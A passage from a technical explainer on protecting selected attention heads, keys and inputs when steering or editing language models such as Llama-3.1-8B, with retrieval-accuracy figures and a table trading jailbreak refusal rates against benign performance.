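SKOP protects how the selected heads divide attention between focus and tail tokens, on inputs like those used to find the directions. Those inputs averaged about 250 tokens, and the protection weakened on much longer ones. In tests of finding a fact in a long text, accuracy at 1,000 tokens was 99.8% with SKOP and 100% without steering. At 16,000 tokens, it was 88.2% with SKOP, 97.8% without steering and 72.6% with ordinary query steering. A larger step along the remaining directions can still divert attention, because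 the projection leaves 10% of the squared key differences in place.

### Choosing what to protect

Whoever builds such an edit must choose how many readers and inputs to protect, and each one added leaves fewer directions in which the edit can act. Based on the earlier row counts for Llama-3.1-8B, protecting one layer's keys leaves most of the stream free, but protecting its queries as well may leave nothing. For inputs, Llama-3-8B's keys for stored facts have 14,336 coordinates, so protecting 10,000 edited facts exactly could leave as few as 4,336 dimensions, even before counting the facts from Wikipedia. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that AlphaEdit declines for this kind of reason.

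Sheng and colleagues measured the trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B by varying the share of eigenvalues that they treat as zero:

| Protected directions, out of 4,096 | Jailbreak attempts refused | Average benign score |
|---|---|---|
| 3,686 | 82% | 67.4 |
| 2,867 | 92% | 67.3 |
| 1,638 | 92% | 67.3 |
| 410 | 98% | 63.4 |
| 41 | 99% | 42.1 |

Protecting more than 1,638 directions brought almost no benefit on these tests, and protecting 3,686 made the defense weaker. The benign score alone would not have shown the weaker defense, so one should measure both the intended effect and the side effects at several levels of protection.

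A practical first step is to project the concept vector away from every protected reader and test whether the remainder still has the intended effect. If it doesn't, the effect probably depends on those readers. One can then protect only the part of their output that matters most, as SKOP does, or make the edit depend on the input, as AlphaSteer does. An input-dependent edit still requires the inputs that should change to differ from the protected ones. A harmful prompt whose state lies entirely in the span of the benign sample gets no steering at any strength.
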